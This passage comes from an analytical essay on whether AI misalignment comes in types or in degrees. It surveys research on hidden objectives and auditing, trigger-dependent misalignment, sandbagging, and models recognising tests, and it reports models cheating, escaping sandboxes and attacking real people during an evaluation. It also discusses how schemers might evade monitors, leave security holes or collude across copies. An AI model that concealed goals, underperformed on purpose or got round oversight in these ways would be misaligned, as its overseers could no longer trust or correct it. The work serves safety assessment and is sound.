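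The first is that the seven directions overlap. The desirable traits point in similar directions, and the undesirable ones point roughly the other way. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5 after reversing the undesirable traits, even random drift would put about 57% of the variance on one axis. The share Nghiem and colleagues found would then be less impressive than it looks, but the actual overlap could be smaller.

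Harmless training also moves models along the axis. The researchers trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. For two of the four models, the sensible answers caused 65% and 72% as much drift across the seven traits as the dangerous ones. Yet misalignment stayed below 0.5% in every model after training on sensible answers, and reached 7% to 26% after training on dangerous ones. The amount of drift may mostly reflect how much training has changed a model.

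A model's position on the axis does not fully determine how often it gives misaligned answers. Two runs of the same model had moved equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time and the other 29%. A monitor that used only this axis missed 19% of the checkpoints with a misalignment rate above 6%, while one that used all seven traits missed under 2%. Much of the information about danger is therefore in the other six dimensions, even though they explain little of the variance in drift.

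Two groups using different methods each found a dominant axis, but evidently not the same one. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models misaligned by fine-tuning on different datasets converge on a similar direction. When Nghiem and colleagues analyzed the same kind of model, only 0.34% of that direction's variance lay within their seven-trait space, about the same as for a random direction.

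A monitor of this kind rarely gives advance warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behavior crossed the threshold. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in four it did so afterward. The early signal that Wang and colleagues found therefore does not seem to be a general rule, though they compared finished models trained on different amounts of bad data, whereas the monitoring study followed models over time.

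### Whether better behavior carries over

If misalignment is a single dimension, training that improves a model in one area should also improve it in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and fairness. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its scores across all 53 were 9 percentage points higher on average.

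In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating. On coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The published error bars reflect variation between samples, not between repeated training runs, so some of the smaller gains may be luck, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

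The same paper contains evidence against a single dimension. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11, and the first principal component explained 28% of the variance. In Petrova and Burden's survey, the corresponding figures were 0.54 and 60%. Models from one company may be too similar for a general factor to stand out, and Petrova and Burden's use of a single AI judge may have inflated their correlations.

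These results are compatible because a training experiment measures the effect of a change to a model, while a survey measures how existing models differ. Fertilizer may make every plant in a garden taller and leafier, even if the taller plants in an untreated garden are no leafier than the rest. Likewise, one change in training can improve many kinds of behavior at once, although those kinds vary separately among released models. Broad improvement after training shows that the behaviors share a cause that developers can influence, but not that this cause accounts for most of the differences between models.

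In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on situations that closely resembled a test of fictional dilemmas. The models did better on that test, but separate audits of their behavior showed no improvement. Training them to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the models' own misbehavior on the same test to about zero.

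The one-factor model can accommodate both companies' results. Practice on similar cases could change a test's residual, the part of the score that the factor does not explain, without changing the factor. Similarly, practicing one type of puzzle may raise an IQ score without making someone more intelligent. After such narrow practice, the score is a poor indicator of anything beyond the test. Health conversations that reward honesty and caution could change the factor itself.

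But several dimensions could explain the results just as well, because conversations that reward honesty, caution and fairness may improve three separate traits. Comparing the ratio of gains across different kinds of training would help to decide between these explanations. If there is only one dimension, and one kind of training improves deception scores by 10 points and sabotage scores by 5, then another kind that improves deception scores by 4 points should improve sabotage scores by about 2. A different ratio would mean that there is a second dimension or that the training affected one of the tests alone. Comparing the gains from OpenAI's two versions of the training could provide a first check.

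*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that the proportions do differ. Africa and Mani first gave each of 108 models one of four flaws, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by choosing the answer it is most confident in. The training generally reduced cheating and emergent misalignment but made flattery worse. Each method reduced flattery in only 12% to 42% of runs.

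Africa and Mani's explanation is that self-agreement strengthens whatever a model does reliably. Flattery was stable across rewordings and repeated samples, so training reinforced it, while the other two flaws were more erratic and tended to disappear. A single dimension can't easily explain why one method pushed two flaws in opposite directions. However, the flaws were in different models, so the experiment does not show how flattery and cheating would change together in one model.

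## Models trained to have a hidden objective

Researchers can also decide a model's class in advance by training it to have a hidden objective. They then don't have to infer the class from statistics and can study how a model of a known class looks to people who know nothing about its training.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique to get around the concealment, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model that has learned to hide its objective as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

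An objective like this has no typical behavior. Suppose a reward model overrated long answers, confident medical advice and heavily commented code. A model that sought high scores from it would show all three habits, and a survey would probably record them as three unrelated minor flaws. A latent class analysis could connect them only if several models in the sample shared the objective, but an auditor who studies one model closely can look for a single explanation for all three.

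A team that has learned a model's hidden objective cannot investigate the same model again, so researchers have since used AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent, holding hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had implanted in test models.

Models that do not hide their objectives are easier to identify. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two benign models. The audit identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. But with only two benign models, a method that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still have a 25% chance of flagging neither.

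### AuditBench

AuditBench is a larger collection, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation, such as praising everything Anthropic researchers do or slightly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four main versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, for each behavior. They implanted the behavior with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them on rewritten conversations in which the model kept the behavior secret. For half of the models, they also penalized the original confessions.

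An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI to write many pieces of raw text for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training in concealment, and 22.2% for those that had learned it from conversations and had the stricter training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

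Detection also depended on how well the test suited the behavior. In ordinary conversation, the auditing agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations from another auditing program, the figures were 37 and 41. The same model's hidden behavior can therefore be easy or hard to detect depending on the test.

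Thinking of the right hypothesis is part of the difficulty. In one case, the summaries clearly described a model that became more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with one. A survey with a fixed list of indicators has the same weakness, since it can only measure behaviors its designers thought of.

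AuditBench and the earlier audits show that such classes are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them, or how often. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the 14 behaviors and made equal numbers of models with each, so the collection can't be used to estimate base rates. The detection rates may not apply to other models. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal activity, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems developed more diffusely.

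### A model that is misaligned only in some contexts

Developers could also produce a hidden class by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied the effect of mixing a small amount of harmful data with a larger amount of good data, as could happen in normal training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

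The models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers usually ask to detect emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues then rewrote those questions to mention fish or the sea. In one, for example, the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers to the fishing question 8.7% of the time. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about a seafood dinner party.

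Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Qureshi (2026) that the model might suggest stealing cargo from ships. According to the published summary of that interview, the model became misaligned whenever prompts mentioned the sea. This is an exaggeration, since more than 90% of answers were not misaligned even on the fishing question. An evaluator who asked about the sea once or twice would probably notice nothing.

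The effect was stronger with insecure code. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation, GPT-4o seemed aligned on the standard questions. When told to format its answers as Python strings, as in a coding task, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction.

Averaging over many tests hides this difference. If 20 of a test's 1,000 questions ask for a Python string, a model that fails 22.3% of those 20 and none of the others will fail four or five questions, about 0.45% of the total. A slightly error-prone model that fails 0.45% of questions of every kind will get the same score. Both would look like mild cases on a single dimension of misalignment. But on 1,000 new questions that all ask for a Python string, the first would fail about 223 and the second four or five.

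This difference is qualitative by De Boeck, Wilson and Acton's second criterion, because the two models respond differently to the same change in the question. It does not follow that the models themselves form types, since models trained on different mixtures can differ by degree. With the Python instruction, GPT-4.1's misalignment rate was 31.2% when insecure code made up 20% of the training data and 43.3% when it made up 90%. The sharp contrast is between contexts within one model, so conversations may fall into two types even though models may lie on a continuum.

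GPT-4o's average misalignment rate with the Python instruction rose steadily with the share of insecure code in its training data. But on a question in which the user offered to grant the model one wish, the rate rose and then fell as the share increased. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three key mixtures and concluded that the reversal was not noise. This pattern is inconsistent with a single scale of misalignment on which more bad data always moves a model further along.

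Later training on good data can reduce misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues took models misaligned by training on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, and nearly all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

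Another experiment used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behavior seem acceptable, so that the model does not learn it as part of its general character. The training data included biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler without naming him, and the added instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Nine of the ten trained models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction. Given a new instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some of the nine never called themselves Hitler, while others did up to 90% of the time.

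Models trained with different random seeds can therefore differ greatly in what triggers them, even when their ordinary behavior looks much the same. Nine runs are too few to show whether the models fall into groups. But the result suggests that a study of repeated training should test each run with several triggers, since these nine models could have looked like a single class on the standard questions.

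### Person-fit statistics

Even if conditional misalignment looks like a low score on a dimension of misalignment, which questions the model fails may still reveal it. If misalignment varies along a single dimension, a slightly misaligned model should mainly fail questions that many other models also fail. A model with a hidden trigger may pass those questions and fail ones that almost every other model passes.

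Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern of answers is for someone with a given overall level. Psychologists use them to detect cheating and careless answers on human tests. One of the most common starts from an item response model, which gives the probability Pⱼ that a model at a certain level will pass question j. If xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

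l₀ = Σⱼ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

The statistic compares this with the value expected at that level:

l_z = (l₀ − E(l₀)) / SD(l₀)

A value near 0 is typical, and a large negative value means that the pattern is surprising.

Suppose a test has ten easy questions that models at a certain level pass 90% of the time and ten hard ones that they pass half of the time. All the questions have the same discrimination, so models with the same total score get the same estimated level. Two models each pass 14 questions:

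| Model | Easy questions passed | Hard questions passed | Total | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pattern | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Unusual pattern | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 14 | −4.2 |

The unusual pattern is about 6,600 times less probable than the ordinary one, but both have the same total score, so a taxometric test that sorted models by total score would not distinguish them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this method in the same study that found three factors in safety benchmarks. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. One group of models received this instruction for every question, a second only for each model's weakest category of harmful request, and a third only when a certain phrase appeared. The last two groups imitate a model that sandbags, or deliberately misrepresents itself on a test, by selectively behaving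 better than it normally would.

With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught at least 80% of the selective cases under every wording of the instruction. It caught only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout, because a model that acts cautious throughout looks like one that really is more cautious. Comparing a model's level with its own earlier results caught 84% of these models, but this requires results from when the model was behaving normally.

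A hidden class of AI systems could show up as responses that fit the dimensional model poorly, instead of as high scores. But if 5% of systems belonged to such a class, and a test for poor fit caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others, about two thirds of the flagged systems would be false alarms.

Misfit also has harmless causes, such as whether a model has memorized the text a copyright question asks for, and it may only indicate a second dimension. The evidence for a class would be stronger if several unrelated models unexpectedly failed the same questions and had little else in common.

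The method works only if the test contains the trigger. The models trained on poisonous fish recipes passed all eight standard questions, so their answers matched those expected of an aligned model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that were following an instruction, and they note that a scheming model might vary its answers in ways that are harder to catch.

### When a model recognizes the test

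The main obstacle to finding a dangerous class of models is that its members may have evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that they may be undergoing a test. A schemer with this ability could behave well on every indicator at once, so measuring more indicators would not help.

Suppose ordinary models deceive in 3% of tests. Models in a hidden class deceive 30% of the time when they do not recognize a test and 1% of the time when they do. If they recognize half of the tests, their measured rate is 15.5%, and the class should be fairly easy to find. If they recognize 93%, their rate is about 3%, the same as ordinary models. If they recognize every test, their rate is 1% and they will look like the most honest models in the survey, which would make low scores poor evidence of low risk.

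The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls evaluation awareness a key issue for alignment evaluations, because models may change their behavior when they recognize a test. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems were weakening in the models AISI tested before release. However, a model can recognize a test without acting on it, and an honest model may also notice that a scenario is artificial.

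Anthropic tried to measure when a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored how closely signs of this awareness were connected to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the evidence tied awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

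Varying how obvious a test is can show whether a model behaves differently when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

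The line cut Fable 5.2's odds of cheating by a factor of about 6.8, but Fable 5.1's by a factor of only 1.2. If the two models differed only in degree, the factor should be about the same for both. The difference suggests that the newer model responds to tests differently, though two models from one company and one tempting task are not enough to show that a distinct class exists. The results are also reported as very tentative.

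Models sometimes misbehave even when they believe they are being tested. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model can therefore score higher on one indicator because it believes nothing is real, and lower on another because it is trying to pass the test. The correlations between indicators may then partly reflect how models respond to tests rather than what they are disposed to do elsewhere.

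A model that already suspects nearly every test may behave the same with or without an obvious cue that it is being tested, so comparing the two conditions would reveal little about its behavior in ordinary use. The comparison needs at least some situations that the model takes to be real. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment for this purpose, but the problem remains if the model can recognize the simulation.

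## What each reading implies for risk assessment

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs different estimates depending on how misalignment is structured. If misalignment is dimensional, the assessor should estimate a level, such as how often the model deceives people, and the tail, meaning how often it does something far worse than usual. If misalignment is categorical, the assessor should estimate the probability that the model belongs to a dangerous class. A hybrid requires both, because members of the class may act on a hidden objective often or hardly ever. The expected harm is then

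E(harm) = πH₁ + (1 − π)H₀

Here π is the probability that the model belongs to the class, H₁ is the expected harm from a member, and H₀ is the expected harm from any other model. A purely dimensional assessment has no π and estimates a single level of harm. A purely categorical assessment treats H₁ and H₀ as fixed and estimates only π.

### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If it fails at a steady rate p, and the tests are independent and resemble ordinary use, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Over a million similar tasks, the assessor should allow for up to about 1,000 failures. Ten times as many tests without a failure would lower the bound to about 0.01%.

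Now suppose the assessor starts with a 5% probability that the model belongs to a dangerous class, whose members fail 0.1% of such tests while other models never fail. A member has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000, so Bayes' rule gives

P(member | 3,000 passes) = (0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.003

The probability of membership falls from 5% to about 0.3%. But if members behave perfectly whenever someone tests them, they are as likely as any other model to pass, and the probability stays at 5% however many tests the model passes. In between are members that behave well in the tests they recognize and fail 0.1% of the rest:

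| Share of tests that members recognize | Chance that a member passes all 3,000 | Probability of membership afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 74% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 5% |

An assessor seldom knows which row applies. If members are equally likely to recognize all of the tests or none of them, 3,000 clean results lower the probability to 2.7%, and more testing of the same kind cannot bring it below about 2.6%. The assessor lacks a measure of evaluation invariance, cheema's term for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

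The remaining probability that a model belongs to the dangerous class can matter more than its failure rate. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $100 and a member of the dangerous class would eventually do $1 billion of damage. Over a million tasks, a 0.1% failure rate costs $100,000. A 0.3% probability of membership adds about $3 million to the expected cost, and a 5% probability adds $50 million. These figures are invented, but possible membership will still add more to the expected cost than ordinary failures do whenever members are vastly more harmful than other models.

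### Base rates and false alarms

An assessor who suspects that a dangerous class exists can also use a detector, such as an audit or a measurement of the model's internal activity. In 1955 Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen showed how much a psychological test's value depends on the base rate of the condition it tests for. Suppose 2% of models belong to the dangerous class, and a detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of other models (its specificity). Among 10,000 models, it would flag 180 of the 200 members and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only about 27% of the flagged models would belong to the class.

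Meehl and Rosen also compared tests with always predicting the more common outcome. Calling all 10,000 models safe would produce 200 errors, all of them misses, while the detector would produce 510 errors. The detector would avoid 180 of the misses but add 490 false alarms, so it could still be worth using if a miss does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. The assessor can also test the flagged models again. If a second detector had the same accuracy and made independent errors, 87% of the models that both flagged would be members. Two detectors that examined the same transcripts would probably share some errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

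Nobody knows the base rate for AI. With Carlsmith's 25% estimate for schemers instead of 2%, the first detector's alarms would be right 86% of the time. With a base rate of 0.1%, they would be right about 2% of the time. The record of earlier models does not narrow this range much. Even if a developer had built 20 independent models that were all certainly safe, the 95% upper bound on the base rate would be 14%. Real models from one developer are closely related, so their record is weaker evidence.

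If misalignment is a continuum, the base rate is the share of models above the cutoff the assessor chooses. Many false alarms would then be models just below the cutoff, which are nearly as misaligned as those just above it.

### The cost of a cutoff

Sorting models into safe and unsafe discards information if the underlying trait is continuous. Kristian Markon, Michael Chmielewski and Christopher Miller measured this loss for mental disorders in a 2011 meta-analysis of 58 studies with nearly 60,000 participants. They compared discrete measures, such as diagnoses, with continuous ones, such as symptom scores. Continuous measures had 15% higher reliability and 37% higher validity, which is how strongly a measure correlates with other things it ought to predict.

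Statistical theory predicts a loss of about this size. If a normally distributed tendency has a correlation of r with later harm, a label based on a cutoff has a correlation of only

r × φ(c) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of models above the cutoff c, and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve there. A cutoff at the median keeps 80% of the correlation. One that separates the top quarter keeps 73%, so going back to the full scores would raise the correlation by about 36%, close to the figure in the meta-analysis. A cutoff that separates the worst 2% keeps only 35%. Labels that single out a few very bad models are therefore especially poor at predicting harm across the whole population.

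A developer that labels every model with a deception rate above 10% "deceptive" treats rates of 11% and 60% alike. A release decision still has to be yes or no, but the assessor can record the rate itself and wait until that decision to choose a cutoff that suits the model's use. A 5% deception rate might be tolerable in a video game character but not in a medical adviser.

Averaging across a real class boundary causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of belonging to a class that deceives 30% of the time and a 95% chance of belonging to one that never deceives. Its expected deception rate is 1.5%, but its actual rate is either 0% or 30%. An assessor who reported only the average would wrongly suggest that the model is mildly deceptive.

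### Why schemers would be riskier than reward seekers

Carlsmith gives three reasons to worry more about schemers than about reward seekers. The reasons concern honest tests, time horizons and deliberate underperformance, and some depend more than others on schemers being a distinct type.

An honest test creates a situation in which a model's best option really is to reveal its goals, rather than tricking the model into revealing them. For example, developers could give a model full control over the process that sets its reward and see whether it abuses that control. A reward seeker will, and developers then know which incentives it responds to. They don't know what to offer a schemer, however. Carlsmith suggests free use of a secure computing cluster, but the schemer may want something the cluster can't provide, or may expect to gain more by waiting.

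Most of this contrast disappears if the difference is one of degree. A model that mainly wants reward will take it even if it also has some desire for long-term power, so developers who think they know what the model wants would miss its desire for power, which matters most.

The second reason is that the reward seeker has a shorter time horizon. Carlsmith also expects reward seekers to be less ambitious in general. A model that wants three to five paperclips by 5 p.m. can get nearly everything it wants without seizing power, unlike one that wants as many paperclips as possible for all time. This reason still applies if models differ only in degree. If a model values each month half as much as the month before, a takeover six months away is worth less than 2% as much to it as an immediate one. If it discounts by 1% a month, the later takeover is worth 94% as much. An assessor could still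 treat longer horizons as more dangerous, but no boundary would separate safe models from schemers.

Developers may also misjudge how far ahead a model's goals extend. Carlsmith imagines a model that cares about the reward recorded for it in a database and wants no one to ever change that number. Even though its episode might last only an hour, the model would have a reason to keep power indefinitely.

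The third reason is that schemers are more likely to underperform on purpose. In Carlsmith's example, developers ask a model to hack a computer so that a blue banana appears on the screen. They can't do this themselves, but they can see whether it worked and reward success. A reward seeker will therefore show its full ability, while a schemer may hide it. A schemer may also start undermining human control early, for instance by leaving security holes in a laboratory's code so that it can escape later. Carlsmith compares a reward seeker's flawed work to software written to impress a boss who knows nothing about computers, and a schemer's to software that secretly embezzles money.

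If misaligned dispositions lie on a continuum, a model would fail the banana task only if its desire for power were fairly strong, since failing lowers its reward, but a weak desire might be enough for it to leave a security hole that no grader notices. This reading therefore does least to weaken the argument that early undermining is a danger, and it extends that danger to models that are mostly reward seekers.

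Carlsmith also gives a reason why schemers might be less dangerous than this suggests. If humans caught one, they could study it and use it as a warning to others, so schemers might avoid any misbehavior until they were very confident of success. If so, schemers would be about as safe as reward seekers while humans remained in control. Even an assessor who is certain that a system is a schemer would therefore be uncertain about H₁.

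### Copies of one model

A company may run thousands of copies of a model and have some of them check the work of others. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of sabotaging code it writes and a 1% chance of approving sabotaged code it reviews. If these failures are independent, the chance that one copy writes sabotaged code and three reviewers all approve it is one in 100 million. But if 1% is the probability that the model belongs to a class that sabotages work, all four copies belong to it or none do. The chance that sabotage gets through could then be close to 1%. Among 10,000 copies, the expected number of saboteurs is 100 in both cases, but in the second case the actual number is either 0 or 10,000.

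On the dimensional view too, it is doubtful that copies of a model can review each other independently, because they share the same position on every dimension and the same blind spots. A reviewer from an unrelated developer is less likely to have the same hidden objective, though similar training could produce similar flaws. Products with different names may also be the same model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, so a hidden objective in one would be present in the other.

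Copies that belong to the same class can still behave differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the security evaluation in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, so the 95% interval for the rate in that setup is roughly 11% to 35%. However, the 43 runs count as a single case when the question is what kind of model Mythos 5 is.

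Shared membership also helps developers, because catching one copy reveals the class of all the others. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt at sabotage, they have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on a similar argument, that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts and that monitors would detect at least one. But the 99.5% figure holds only if the monitors' misses are independent. If every copy exploits the same gap in the monitoring, 50 attempts may be no easier to catch than one.

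### Forecasting rare behavior from the tail

A developer can test a model thousands of times, but the public may send it billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in testing. A single answer either shows a bad behavior or doesn't, but every query has an elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the behavior. Even a query that the model nearly always handles well may have a probability slightly above zero. The method converts each p into a score,

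ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assumes that among the riskiest queries, the share S(ψ) with scores above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1%. The line then gives minimums of 4.6% for the riskiest 0.01% and 13% for the riskiest 0.001%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the bad behavior about one time in eight.

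Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude models would reveal how to make dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 queries would be to elicit this information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from developers) that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then answered two-option questions, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. The researchers used samples in which no prompt led to the misaligned choice to forecast the share of all prompts that would lead to it. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Average behavior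 was evidently a poor guide to the extremes. The questions were artificial, though, and the researchers note that a model may act differently in open-ended situations.

The method assumes that a model's rare failures are the far end of the same distribution as its near misses. This is a dimensional assumption about queries to one model, so it could hold even if models themselves fall into types. The assumption fails for a model with a hidden trigger. If the model misbehaves only when a query contains a phrase that occurs once in a million queries, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries will show no sign of the misbehavior.

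Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in actual use, and they suggest drawing test queries from past usage. This would also give a model fewer clues that it was in a test. It would not help with new uses, or with attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe responses for a specified distribution of prompts, and applies the method to ten open-weight models. The estimates agree closely with direct sampling wherever both are available, but the paper makes no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. Assessors most need estimates for those rarer events, which are also the least validated because direct sampling can't reach them.

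### Anthropic's rates and its overall rating

Developers' own assessments combine several of these quantities. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models broke out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

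This is a large improvement in level, though some of it could reflect the newer model recognizing the test. If Mythos 5.2 still broke out 39% of the time when it didn't suspect a test and never when it did, it would have had to recognize 92% of the scenarios to produce the whole improvement. In the audits, Anthropic tied test awareness to a choice in 43% of transcripts. Recognition at that rate would have lowered the 39% only to 22%. Recognition may well have been more common in the sandbox scenarios than in the audits, but on these figures it probably doesn't account for the whole improvement.

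The improvement is weaker evidence about whether Mythos 5.2 has a hidden objective. A model that broke out carelessly to finish its tasks might stop after better training, while a schemer might stop because it had learned to be careful. Anthropic considers this kind of distinction in its monitoring. It reported the level of certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and also made a judgment about their type, concluding that they were attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal.

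Anthropic's overall risk rating did not follow the sandbox rate. The August *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, even though the sandbox rate had fallen by a factor of more than 12. For Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic had called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

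An unchanged rating is reasonable if it depends mainly on factors such as monitoring or the chance of a hidden class, rather than on the rate of one behavior. But outsiders can't easily tell how much each factor counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the "low" rating but complained that Anthropic collects a great deal of data for such assessments and then decides based on "vibes".

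The *Risk Report* combines categorical and dimensional approaches. It claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which is a statement about the probability of a type. It also claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, which depends on how often known failures happen and how much damage they do. It separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

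The claim about pervasive misalignment relies partly on experience with earlier models and partly on alignment tests. The experience with earlier models supports a base-rate argument, but only from a small number of related models. The strength of the test evidence depends on how often a dangerous model would fail the tests, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked solely from the report, so it could check the reasoning but not supply independent test results.

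Failure rates from audits need similar care. Anthropic advises caution about its estimates for scenarios that its researchers found by searching for interesting failures. They often tailored the details to particular models, so a lower rate for another model may only mean that nobody has found the version that makes it fail.

### When the structure is unknown

An assessor who doesn't know whether a dangerous class exists can assign a probability to its existence. If there is a 50% chance that the class exists, and a 5% chance that the model belongs to it if it exists, then the model has a 2.5% chance of being a member. It is better to report this probability separately from the estimated failure rate, because different evidence changes each. More tests of ordinary behavior improve the estimate of the failure rate, but changing the probability of membership requires tests that members of the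 class would pass at a different rate from other models.

A single test of that kind can be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose every harmless model passes it but a member has only a 20% chance of passing. One pass would lower the probability of membership from 5% to about 1%. Passing 3,000 ordinary tests would lower it only to 3.8% if members recognized 90% of them as tests.

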